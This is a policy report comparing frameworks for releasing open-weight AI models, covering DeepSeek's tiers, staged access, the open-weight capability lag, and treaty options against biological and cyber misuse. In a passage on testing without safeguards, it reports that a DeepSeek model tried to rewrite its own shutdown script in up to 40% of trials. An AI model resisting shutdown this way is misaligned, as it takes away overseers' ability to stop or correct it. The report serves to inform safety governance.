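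How much testing an open-weight model needs depends on how it compares with the best hosted models. One that exceeds them needs the most intensive evaluation, an outside audit and continued monitoring. One that matches them needs standardised tests, and one well below them needs only simplified checks. Because this part of the framework is relative, a model could get only simplified checks if hosted models pull far ahead, even though it can do everything that worried reviewers a year earlier. Tse and colleagues partly guard against this by asking developers to review periodically whether a run of releases has changed where the threshold should be.

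### DeepSeek's three tiers

DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its own policy on 3 December 2026, which was a change of practice. In 2025, *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny* (Chang and Hsiao) relayed a newspaper report that the company had evaluated its models for serious risks without publishing the results.

DeepSeek now approves hosted services and open weights separately, so a model cleared for its website does not automatically qualify for download, as ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) explains. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Cheng (程, 2026) gives the most detailed account in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, a report for the Chinese technology site Zhidx. Evaluators ask what a model can do, whether it tends to do it, and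 whether the safeguards available for that release channel reduce the risk to an acceptable level. They then compare the model with the strongest open-weight model and leading hosted models.

| Tier | Capability in a risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below leading hosted models | A red-line analysis, strict safeguards, a test without service-level safeguards, and approval by an ethics committee |
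| L3 | At least equal to leading hosted models | A red-line analysis showing a documented safety margin, and the committee's approval |

DeepSeek sets the tier separately for each risk area, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). A model with mediocre general scores could therefore still be L3 in biology. For L2 models, the company prioritizes safeguards that keep working after release and must consider a staged release.

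Each risk estimate records how severe the harm would be, how likely it is, how uncertain the estimate is and why, how much risk the release adds, and how much it contributes to the accumulated total. Recording the total partly addresses the problem of small steps, but it does not affect a model's tier. When the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek does not go ahead. 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026) lists its options, which include pausing the release, switching to another version and removing the dangerous capability.

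Every model DeepSeek intends to publish must go through a test without service-level safeguards, whatever its tier. The filters on a hosted service can make a large difference. In Concordia AI's testing, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 12% of the time with filters active and 40% without them, ChinaTechNews reports. But removing the filters leaves the model's trained refusals in place. Unless DeepSeek also trains those away, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, its results will understate what a downloader could do. Tse and colleagues ask for this more demanding test, with simulated tampering and full access to the weights for auditors.

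### One model under both frameworks

Suppose a developer has a language model that scores 62% on a biology test with its safeguards removed. The best open-weight model scores 60% and the best hosted model 75%. Reviewers judge that the new model has crossed a yellow line for biological weapons but not a red one, and that DNA suppliers' screening is inconsistent.

| What happens | DeepSeek's tier | Concordia AI and Z.AI's zone |
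|---|---|---|
| The developer applies both frameworks today | L2 | Yellow |
| Another company publishes an open-weight model that scores 65% | L1 | Probably still yellow |
| Better fine-tuning raises the new model's score to 76% | L3 | Yellow, or red if the model now crosses a red line |
| All DNA suppliers begin to screen orders | L2 | Yellow or green |

The frameworks already differ. DeepSeek's committee could approve an L2 model for unrestricted download at once, since the policy only requires it to consider a staged release. But for a model in the yellow zone, the developer has to restrict or stage the release.

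The two frameworks differ more when a rival publishes a better model. The developer's own model is as dangerous as before and defences have not improved, yet DeepSeek's policy would no longer require a red-line analysis or the committee's approval. Under the other framework, the reviewers' reasons for choosing yellow still stand. The developer could argue for green, because Tse and colleagues accept that a model adds little risk if it only repeats what is already cheap and accessible. But it would have to make that argument, whereas DeepSeek's policy moves the model down a tier automatically.

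By contrast, better DNA screening could move the model towards green but would not change DeepSeek's tier, because the tiers compare models with each other and only the red-line analysis accounts for defences.

DeepSeek's tiers are easier to apply consistently because the scores determine the tier, whereas careful reviewers could weigh the four factors differently and choose different zones. But the scores need a margin of error. On a test of 100 questions, chance alone could easily produce the two-point lead that puts this model in L2 instead of L1.

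### Staged release and vetted access

A threshold can lead to a staged release rather than a choice between full release and none. Z.AI, citing dual-use risks, staged its release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Vetted security partners tested the model first, and Z.AI then widened access and offered it as a hosted service before publishing the weights. This account comes from Z.AI's own statement, which Tse and colleagues use as an illustration.

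Staged release works better for software risks than for biological ones, because a few weeks of early access are enough to fix many software flaws but not to prepare a vaccine. For biological risks, the early stages are useful mainly for what testers learn from them.

Özcan and colleagues suggest restricting access to some models instead of releasing them publicly. Credentialed researchers could apply to download the weights through a verified-access programme, much as they do for sensitive medical data from the UK Biobank. Others could work in a sandbox, a closed environment where they can experiment with a model without holding its weights.

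Vetted downloads keep much of the research value of open weights, but a single leak would make the weights openly available. If 500 approved users each had a one in 1,000 chance of leaking the weights in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 39%. With 50 users it would be about 5%. Meta offered its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and copies were circulating publicly within about a week. A sandbox avoids this problem because users don't download the weights, although it would make some research on models' internal workings harder.

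### Managed access to biological AI tools

The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework covers only general-purpose models, so biological AI tools need a threshold of their own. Carter and Butchello (2026) propose one in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit. They sort tools into four levels by how useful their abilities would be for misuse. Under their proposal, only level 1 tools, which have very little such ability, would be fully open to everybody. For levels 2 to 4, users would have to show that they are legitimate, with stricter requirements as the risk rises.

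The requirements also depend on how much access the user gets. Someone who only sends requests to a hosted tool could pass a lighter check than someone who downloads the weights, because the developer can monitor the hosted version and keep its safeguards in place. Google DeepMind already does something similar with AlphaFold 3. Anybody can use a hosted version, but only people with an academic or other non-commercial affiliation can download the weights.

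Withholding the weights may not be enough because, as Carter and Butchello note, a competent user with enough computing power can train an equivalent tool from published code and data. They think developers can still publish both if training is prohibitively expensive. But it may not stay that expensive for long, since many biological tools are small compared with language models. A threshold for these tools should therefore apply to the combination of code, data and weights that a developer publishes.

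Some of the experts Carter and Butchello interviewed also expected basic user checks to make it harder for language models and other automated programs to access a hosted tool. But checks can exclude honest scientists, especially those outside well-known institutions, and Carter and Butchello want the criteria to allow for researchers in varied circumstances. Their proposal draws on case studies, interviews and a workshop, so it is better evidence of what developers consider workable than of how much misuse the checks would prevent.

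### The tiered proposal in *Beyond the Binary*

Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels would extend graded access to advanced AI in general. They want developers to open a model only as far as they have shown is safe. Most models would stay fully open, and developers wouldn't have to withdraw existing ones. A model that exceeds a safety threshold but has clear scientific value could go to verified researchers. Some future models might be too dangerous to open at all. The restrictions could loosen if better ways of tracing and protecting weights appear.

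Government AI safety institutes would lead work on thresholds and test methods, and coordinate them across countries. Özcan and colleagues would like formal international standards eventually but consider the process of setting them too slow for now. They suggest that developers present a safety case, a structured argument that links precise claims about a model to evidence. A permanent group of specialists would advise the institutes, as the Scientific Advisory Board advises the body that oversees the chemical weapons treaty. Alternatively, the institutes could work with national security agencies, use classified information in their tests and pass on guidance that leaves out dangerous details.

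Özcan and colleagues illustrate the need for common standards with an example from 2025. Anthropic had flagged its hosted model Opus 4 as a possible help in making weapons, while DeepSeek published R1 with few restrictions, even though R1 did better than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. The comparison is suggestive at best because, as the paper acknowledges, general benchmarks aren't equivalent to the undisclosed tests behind Anthropic's judgment, and R1 could have been better overall but weaker in biology. DeepSeek's separate tiers for each risk area would now avoid that confusion.

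The proposal puts the burden of proof on the developer. Under marginal risk analysis, as Kapoor and colleagues framed it, critics must show that a release would add risk. Özcan and colleagues want developers to give credible evidence that they can deal with the risk. Hardly any developer of a highly capable model could do so with today's safeguards, so the proposal might keep the most capable models closed for years. Özcan and colleagues accept that this may be the safest course, but anyone who values open weights for research or independence will see it as in effect a ban. The outcome depends largely on where the institutes set the threshold, which the proposal doesn't specify.

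### How thresholds fail

Vague wording is the most common weakness. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored policies on how well they define the risks companies will tolerate, and every company got less than 25%. Many companies used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Some also change their policies without publishing what changed and why, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a policy has become stronger or weaker.

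The EU's voluntary Code of Practice is more demanding. Measure 4.1, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), requires "clear and measurable thresholds" for each systemic risk. Under Measure 4.2, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), a company must decide whether to develop or release a model based on whether the risk is acceptable. Neither Chinese framework would easily meet the first requirement. DeepSeek relies on expert judgment instead of fixed numerical limits, and Tse and colleagues rely on an overall judgment. A numerical threshold would not automatically be better, since a precise score on a poor test can mislead, but it would at least allow the public to see when a developer fails to meet it.

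DeepSeek has also not promised to publish the analysis behind its safety margin, so other governments would have to take its word that an L3 model was far enough from a red line. Cheng considers how to quantify such a margin an open question for the whole industry. Some secrecy is justified because a detailed account of what a model still can't do could help an attacker, but that doesn't justify withholding it from an official tester.

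Developers also judge their own models. DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members from management and teams including safety, legal and product. It may invite outside experts when necessary, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026). The company separates the people who test models from those who manage releases, which helps, but both groups work for a business that benefits from the release. Liu (刘, 2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, doubts whether promises like these will hold when safety conflicts with commercial interest.

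Relative tiers make this conflict worse. A developer that tests its own model less thoroughly than its rivals' models will put its model in a lower tier, perhaps without intending to cheat. It could get the same result through its choice of tests or reference models. Outside evaluation reduces the problem only if the evaluator is independent, and DeepSeek itself commissioned Concordia AI's recent assessment of its model.

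Finally, a threshold can be applied too late. A developer that first tests for biological risk shortly before launch has already chosen the training data, spent most of the money and perhaps announced a date. It is also late to start filtering the data. Moonshot cut hacking material late, and this had only a modest effect. Tse and colleagues want developers to estimate before training how much more dangerous a model would be without its safeguards, because this difference tends to widen as models grow.

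### From a company threshold to an international one

DeepSeek's policy refers to the red-line categories in the earlier framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and Tse and colleagues use the same categories. Two leading Chinese developers of open-weight models, DeepSeek and Z.AI, therefore already describe unacceptable biological risk in partly the same terms. Governments could build on these terms, but the threshold would need several changes before other countries could rely on them.

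The most important requirement is an absolute limit on dangerous help that stays the same whatever competitors release. Comparisons with other models could still determine how much testing a model needs, but a model that gives dangerous help should not pass because a rival's model gives more. Since proper trials are slow, the assessment would probably have to combine a written test with a smaller practical one, and err on the side of caution when the results are unclear.

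An independent body would also have to choose the tests and reference models, receive the weights before release and fine-tune them as an attacker would. The developer could keep its safety margin private but would have to disclose it to that body, which could then refuse the release. The rules could require developers to notify the body before training begins if they plan to use more than a set amount of compute, since filtering the training data is still easy at that stage. Biological AI tools would need a separate threshold based on what they can do, because many are too small to reach a compute threshold.

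Societal resilience is the hardest part of a threshold to apply internationally. Under the Concordia AI and Z.AI framework, the same model can be acceptable in a well-prepared society and unacceptable in a poorly prepared one. But a developer can't limit published weights to one country, and a contagious disease would spread across borders. A threshold based on the defences of the least prepared country would be strict everywhere, including in poorer countries that rely on open weights, while one based on the defences of the richest would expose the countries least able to cope with an outbreak. Paying for DNA screening and disease surveillance in poorly prepared countries would narrow the gap in defences and allow a looser threshold for all.

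## Working out whether one country's release defeats the others' restrictions

A release threshold binds only the developers whose governments adopt it. A common objection to an international rule is therefore that if even one country outside it can produce a dangerous model and allows its publication, everyone gains the capability and the restrictions elsewhere achieve nothing.

One country's release defeats the others' restrictions only if several assumptions hold. Someone outside the rule must be able to build the model and choose to publish it. Attackers must be able to find it, run it and get useful help from it. The delay before publication must also be worth nothing, because otherwise the restrictions achieved something. Two older theories help explain why somebody is likely to publish and why one publication may be enough, but neither implies that delay is worthless.

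### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine a group of scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publishing the discovery is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and soon the details are widely known. Nobody means any harm, but any member can reveal the discovery, so the most optimistic one decides for the whole group.

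Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse and describe it with a model. Each member of a group estimates the value of an action, with some random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. Suppose the action would do harm, and each of n members has a probability p of wrongly thinking it beneficial. The chance that all of them hold back is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With the errors assumed in one of their examples, a single member would make the mistake about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one member makes it is about 50% in a group of four and about 82% in a group of ten.

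Publishing weights fits the model well because any capable developer can do it and nobody can reverse it. National laws don't remove the problem, because the country that views a release most favourably is the most likely to allow it. Harmful releases are also more likely than honest misjudgment alone would make them, because developers want customers and governments want influence.

The formula assumes, however, that the release would do harm. If it would do good, the same mechanism helps, because one bold developer can release the model despite everyone else's excessive caution. Bostrom and colleagues propose that people who can act alone should defer more to the group, but they admit that history may not support them. One of their examples is Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, which most of his colleagues would presumably have opposed. A later essay, *The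 Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, emphasizes this admission. But Bostrom and colleagues also say that people may remember the successes better than failures such as the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. Either way, the curse can't establish that a model is dangerous, so that evidence has to come from testing.

### Weakest-link goods

A public good benefits everyone, including those who did nothing to provide it. The amount available is usually the sum of what each party contributes. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that it can also equal the smallest contribution, as when each person looks after one link of a chain. Disease eradication works this way, because a disease that survives in one country can return to the others. Scott Barrett, in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006),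 puts defence against bioterrorism in the same group, since a pathogen released in one country endangers the rest.

People can download the most capable open-weight model that anyone has published, so the least restrained developer determines how much protection everyone gets.

Hirshleifer found that communities tend to underprovide weakest-link goods less than ordinary public goods. A country that neglects its own link loses the good along with everyone else, whereas it can contribute nothing to an ordinary public good and still enjoy what others provide. The last country with smallpox had a strong reason to eliminate it, because it could then stop vaccinating. Even so, *The Smallpox Eradication Game* (Barrett, 2007) reports that the campaign struggled to raise money, although its benefits were more than 400 times its costs. The campaign also depended on help for countries that could not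 eliminate the disease alone.

There is less reason for optimism about open weights than there was about eradicating smallpox. The last developer still publishing weights would gain the users its rivals had given up, while the whole world shared the harm. It would also be one of the few organisations able to train a leading model, so the kind of technical help that eliminated the last smallpox cases would not change its decision to publish.

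Restraint can partly succeed, whereas eradicating a disease either succeeds or fails. Suppose the restrained developers could publish a model that scores 90 on some test of dangerous ability, and the strongest outside developer can only manage 70. The public then gets a model that scores 70 instead of 90, so the outsider's release reduces the benefit of restraint without eliminating it.

### How much depends on who joins

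Suppose ten developers can each build a dangerous model, and each has a 5% chance of publishing it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one release that year is about 40%. If a rule binds eight of them and they comply, the chance falls to about 10%. The remaining two would take five years to reach the 40% that all ten reach in one. Partial membership would therefore probably delay a release by years without preventing it.

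This result assumes that all the developers are equally inclined to publish. The table compares it with a case in which eight are cautious and two are keen.

| Yearly chance that each developer publishes | Nobody bound | Eight bound | Only the other two bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% for all ten | 40% | 10% | 34% |
| 1% for eight, 20% for the other two | 41% | 36% | 8% |

A voluntary agreement is likely to resemble the second row, because developers with no plans to publish lose little by signing. Binding the two developers keen to publish removes most of the risk and binding the eight cautious ones removes almost none, so the number of signatories is a poor measure of a rule's value.

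A rule may also make the developers outside it more likely to publish. With eight rivals no longer releasing open weights, the two in the first row would have more to gain from doing so. If this tripled their yearly chance of publishing to 15% each, the yearly chance of at least one release would be 28% instead of 10%. To cancel the rule's benefit, the chance for each would have to rise to about 23% a year, more than four times the original.

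Developers don't judge independently either, which can lower the chance of a release. If all ten relied on one test and always reached the same decision, that chance would be 5%, the same as for a single developer. Sharing results from separate tests is better still, because the group's average is more accurate than any one estimate. In the example from Bostrom and colleagues, a harmful release would happen about 58% of the time if five developers each acted alone. A majority vote would cut this to about 3%, and acting on the average of their estimates would cut it to about 1%.

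The gains from sharing information disappear if everyone makes the same error, for instance because a model hides an ability from every tester. Bostrom and colleagues also note that sharing information may itself be dangerous, so developers would have to exchange biological test results confidentially. Sharing also doesn't help with a developer that knows its model is dangerous and publishes it anyway. But it needs no treaty and could begin before governments agree on anything else.

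The number of capable developers matters as well. Few organisations can train a leading language model, but many university laboratories can train a biological AI tool. If 100 of them could build a dangerous tool, and each had an independent 1% chance of publishing it in a given year, the chance of at least one publication that year would be 63%. The objection is therefore stronger for biological tools than for the largest language models.

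### The delay that partial restraint buys

Suppose a rule binds all the leading developers. They reach a dangerous capability in January, and the strongest developer outside the rule reaches it in July and publishes at once. The public gets the capability six months later than if one of the leaders had published in January. The delay equals the gap between the leaders and the strongest outsider.

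The leading American companies currently keep their best models hosted for their own reasons, so a gap between those models and the best open-weight ones already exists without a rule. A rule would stop a leading company from closing that gap by publishing its weights. The current open-weight lag is roughly how much time would be lost if a leader published.

Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measures an open-weight model's lag from the first hosted model to reach the same score on a general index. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, when it was still the best open-weight model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects that research group's own estimates over time. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can complete. *How Far Behind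 the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute, and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Epoch AI's Barry, cover only hacking.

| Source | Date | Ability compared | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
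| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of task | About 4.4 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | 93 days |

Most of these figures fall between three and seven months, but they depend on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public ones and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which would make their models look closer to the leaders than they are. Companies may also have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, in which case the true gap is longer.

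It is hard to tell whether the gap is closing. AISI's estimate of the gap in hacking has fallen from 6–10 months for models released in most of 2025, but Barry's later estimate is at the upper end of AISI's new range. In Mozilla's data, the length of tasks that open-weight models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for hosted models. If both rates continued, open-weight models would catch up in about eleven months. This projection is fragile because Mozilla also finds that the gap resets with every round of new releases.

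None of the estimates in the table is for biology. SaferAI's tests of GLM-5.2, which found it a few months behind two leading hosted models, included some biology tasks, but a regulator has little other evidence of how much time a biosecurity rule would gain.

### Kimi K3 as a measured gap

The joint test of Kimi K3 by UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American government testing bodies, shows why a general lag can mislead. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on Raschka's measure when it came out in July 2026. But it scored 32% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's software into working attacks, while the leading US models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 did not gain full control of the target, the most serious kind of attack, in any of the 41 tasks, while the leading US models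 did so in 20 on average.

The gap was also wide in the simulated attack on a company network. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, while the two strongest hosted models completed it in six and seven out of ten. The testers had switched off the US models' outer safeguards, so the comparison reflects ability rather than refusals.

These results are preliminary, and UK AISI and CAISI did not convert them into months. They also cover only hacking, and AISI warns against using its cyber tests to draw conclusions about other abilities. A model that trails badly in hacking may be much closer in biology, where Kimi K3 has the best open-weight scores on two written tests. A regulator would need to make the same kind of comparison on biological tasks, with safeguards disabled on both sides.

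### What widens or narrows the gap

Training a leading model takes very many advanced chips, so export controls on chips can hold some developers back. Their effect on Moonshot is unclear. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has alleged that the company had access to restricted Nvidia chips. Money and chips also don't fully determine whether a developer can keep up. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* says developers with far smaller budgets have historically stayed six to 18 months behind the leading models, and calls the stability of that gap remarkable.

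Some developers may keep up by distillation, training a model on another model's outputs. Kratsios accused Moonshot of doing this with Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain why Kimi K3 is strong in general but weak at hacking. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a rival that copied Fable's answers would get few examples of that skill. If this is right, biology filters on hosted models keep dangerous answers out of rivals' training data as well as away from users. The evidence is circumstantial, though, and a developer could still train on the scientific literature.

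The cost of running a large model might also delay attackers. A Taipei Times (2026) commentary argues that turning an enormous model into a weapon would require immense computing resources, but a single project may not, judging by AISI's figures. One long run of its network attack test cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Those estimates use the developers' advertised prices for hosted versions, and anyone running an altered copy privately would probably pay more. But the barrier does not last, since models small enough for a consumer graphics chip match the best hosted models within a year or less, as Epoch AI found in 2025.

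Whether capable developers continue to publish their models is partly a business decision. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that the long-term gap between open and closed models depends more on economics than on ability, because revenue pays for the next model. According to Taipei Times, Chinese developers may mix open and closed releases but are unlikely to give up openness altogether. Even without a rule, a developer can widen the gap by offering its best model only as a hosted service, and it can narrow the gap just as easily by publishing again.

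### Toner's case for using the delay to build defences

Helen Toner, a researcher in AI policy, thinks that trying to indefinitely prevent dangerous capabilities from spreading is a mistake. *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* distinguishes the frontier from a fixed level of capability. Each new frontier model costs more to train than the last, so governments can keep track of the few organisations able to build one. But the cost of reproducing a given capability falls quickly. A model that once needed a world-class computing cluster may run on a laptop with a gaming chip a couple of years later. Help with making a known pathogen is a fixed capability, so the number of people a government would have to watch keeps growing.

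Nuclear weapons differ from open-weight models because they require enriched uranium, a physical material that inspectors can monitor. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* notes that even with this advantage, nonproliferation has taken decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. Toner imagines a world in which a bomb needed less uranium each year. Eventually anyone with a large enough plot of land would come under suspicion, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

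Toner's alternative is to treat the lag as an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which society knows what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. For biology, the preparations might include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, detecting outbreaks sooner and developing treatments that work against many pathogens. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar case for adaptation, arguing that controlling the spread of AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows and also blocks beneficial uses.

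Toner still supports limited efforts to delay the spread of a capability, and values the current practice of keeping the newest models private for months or years. Better forecasting also lengthens the buffer, because preparation can begin before the first hosted model has the capability.

A simple example shows how delay can save lives. Suppose public access to a dangerous model would add 1,000 expected deaths a year until a defence is ready, and the defence takes two years to build once a hosted model shows the capability. If somebody published an equivalent model immediately, the expected toll would be 2,000 deaths. A six-month lag would reduce it to 1,500, and a two-year lag would reduce it to zero. If nobody built the defence, a six-month lag would still prevent 500 expected deaths, but deaths would then continue at 1,000 a year.

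The current lag is short compared with the time needed to build biological defences. In four months a government could do little more than buy masks and start drafting rules on DNA screening. Toner concedes that the buffer may be too short, especially if AI advances very fast or several threats arrive at once. New techniques could also make an already public model more dangerous, ending the buffer without any new release.

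Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, citing OpenAI's warning that its models were close to being able to do so. The bench trial later found little benefit for novices in the laboratory, which suggests there may be more time left than Toner feared. But several open-weight models now outscore expert virologists on written tests, so the buffer has ended for that part of the capability.

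### Company policies that respond to a rival's release

Most company safety policies are if-then commitments, which require stronger safeguards once a model crosses a threshold. Some also allow companies to weaken safeguards, as in the Anthropic and OpenAI clauses on competitors' releases, and DeepSeek's tiers can have a similar effect.

There is a reasonable argument for such clauses. If anyone can download an equally capable model with no filters, a strict filter on a hosted model stops few determined attackers and still hinders honest scientists. A company that kept its filter might lose those scientists as customers to the less careful rival. Zhang notes that competitive and geopolitical pressures discourage any single developer from holding back.

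But these clauses make the objection to international rules partly self-fulfilling. An outsider's release does limited damage if other companies keep their safeguards, and more if they relax them in response. Some attackers won't know about the outsider's model or won't be able to run it, but they would benefit if a popular hosted service weakened its filters.

A clause that lets a company relax its safeguards after a rival's release should require evidence that the rival's model has the same dangerous ability, based on tests with safeguards off on both models. The company should then be able to relax only its safeguards on that ability. A company that judged Kimi K3 by its general scores might have concluded that a comparable model was already public and relaxed its safeguards against hacking, although the government tests showed that Kimi K3 was far behind in hacking.

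The rules should also depend on how a company responds to a rival's release. A provider that relaxes a filter can restore it if the rival's model turns out to be weaker than it seemed, but a developer that publishes weights cannot take them back. An international rule could therefore let companies adjust filters on hosted models after a release elsewhere, without letting them use that release to justify publishing another dangerous model's weights.

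Barrett's chapter explains why governments are unlikely to deter outsiders by threatening matching releases. A threat has to be both credible and severe enough to change behaviour, and countries rarely carry out punishments that hurt themselves. Publishing a second dangerous model would expose the country that published it to the same attacks as everyone else.

### Stoica's objection and the replies

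Ion Stoica, the Berkeley computer scientist whom Hall interviewed, doubts that restricting American developers would keep capable models from malicious people elsewhere. He also objects to a few companies controlling the most powerful systems. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that American rules penalising open weights would give other countries the lead in open models. According to Mozilla, the US government has debated banning open-weight models and decided against it.

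The current figures largely support Stoica on American open-weight developers. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model in Raschka's comparison, was 177 days behind the hosted leaders on 3 December, compared with 93 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. If Amazon had withheld Ergo, the best model available for download would have been the same. By the same measure, a rule that bound only Chinese developers would hold back the capability of the best downloadable model by about three months.

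His objection is weaker against restrictions on the companies that lead overall. If Anthropic or OpenAI published its best model, the lag would disappear immediately, and defenders against hacking would lose the roughly six months it gives them. Neither company plans to publish, but that could change, and a rule would burden them little in the meantime.

Henry Papadatos of SaferAI gave another reply, telling The Next Web that the industry should not publish dangerous capabilities. He argues that attackers adapt faster than defenders, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, counters that a system which stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos's argument is the stronger one in biology, where defences take far longer to put in place. But it is about the harm a release does, and a restriction avoids that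 harm only if it prevents the release.

The most important reply is that Stoica was talking about American restrictions, while an international rule would aim to include China. His argument is as good a reason to seek an agreement as it is to avoid acting alone. His worry about concentrated power would remain even if every country joined, and it is a reason for a narrow rule that leaves most models open.

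### When one release defeats the rule

One country's release defeats the others' restrictions on any capability that people can already download. It also does so when a developer outside the restrictions is as advanced as those under them and intends to publish a model that attackers can run. A rule that bound only American open-weight developers would fail today for this reason. The same is nearly true of biological AI tools wherever many laboratories can cheaply train a dangerous one from public data.

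When the strongest developer outside the restrictions is some way behind, the claim that its release defeats them is only partly true. The restrictions still delay public access to the capability by the length of the gap, though they can't prevent it for good. The delay is most useful if governments use it to prepare. This is probably the situation for the most advanced abilities of hosted models. Most estimates put the gap at three to seven months, although nobody has measured it properly for biology.

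The claim is false if every developer able to build the model accepts and follows the rule, or if those outside it keep their own models closed. This is easiest for a new capability that only a handful of companies can reach, and it becomes harder every year as the cost of reproducing it falls. The few developers that matter most for the largest language models are in the United States and China, so a rule that both countries joined could work for a time even if most other countries stayed out.

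## Choosing the legal form and winning over the states that release models

A release rule that the United States and China both joined could work for a time, but neither government has proposed one. Its drafters would have to choose a legal form that covers publishing weights, then find a way to get both governments to accept a limit on their own companies. Governments wrote most existing treaties and control lists against biological weapons for pathogens, equipment and specialised know-how, so these rules fit a general AI model badly.

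### What the existing treaties and lists cover

| Instrument | Whom it binds | What it covers | Gap for published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | Nearly 190 states | Biological weapons, and each state's duty to stop people making them | No rule on software or information |
| Security Council Resolution 1540 | Every UN member | Attackers outside government, and controls on listed technology | No list includes the weights of general models |
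| Australia Group and Wassenaar lists | Their members, by political commitment; China is in neither | Pathogens, laboratory equipment, arms, and related technology and software | Public information is exempt |
| A new treaty | States that ratify it | Whatever its drafters agree | Nobody has begun to negotiate one |
| Matched national laws | Developers in each country | Testing or approval before release | Any government can repeal its own law |

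Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans states from ever developing, producing or acquiring biological agents or toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification, or equipment for using them in war. A state that built a weapon with a model's help would breach Article I, but letting a company publish the model would not, because the model is neither an agent nor a delivery system.

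Article III forbids states to transfer such agents or equipment to anyone, or to assist "any State, group of States or international organizations" to make or acquire them. Read literally, the ban on assistance does not cover help given to individuals and terrorist groups, who are the main worry about open weights. A complainant would also have to show that a government had assisted a weapons programme merely by not stopping a company from publishing a model with many lawful uses.

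Article IV is more useful. It requires each party to take "any necessary measures" to prohibit and prevent the making of biological weapons on its territory or anywhere under its control. If a model gave attackers an ability they lacked, a government could reasonably argue that testing before release was a necessary measure. But each government judges for itself what is necessary, so Article IV can justify a national rule but doesn't require one. The parties could partly address this at their next review conference, due by 2027, by recording a shared understanding that Article IV applies to the release of dangerous models. Such an understanding would require consensus and would carry less weight than an amendment.

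According to Goldsmith in *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks*, the convention's deeper problem is that it assumes weapons come mainly from states with complex supply chains, whereas open models could help people outside any government build them. The convention also has very little money and no verification system.

Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires every UN member to outlaw attempts by non-state actors to acquire biological weapons. It also requires members to control "related materials", which include technology that could help someone design or make such a weapon, if a relevant treaty or arrangement covers it or the state has put it on its own control list. A government that listed a class of model weights would therefore have an existing duty to control them, but the resolution doesn't require any government to list them.

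The Security Council could also pass a new resolution that named model weights directly, which would bind every country at once without ratification. The United States and China can each veto a resolution, so neither would have to accept one it opposed, but Russia, France and Britain can veto it too. Many governments would also resent a rule that five countries controlled.

Two informal groups write the main control lists. The Australia Group, founded in 1985, lists pathogens, toxins and laboratory equipment that its members control under their own laws. The Wassenaar Arrangement does the same for conventional arms and for goods with both civilian and military uses. These lists already include some software. In 2021 the Australia Group added certain programs for machines that make DNA, so adding the most dangerous biological AI tools would not be a big change.

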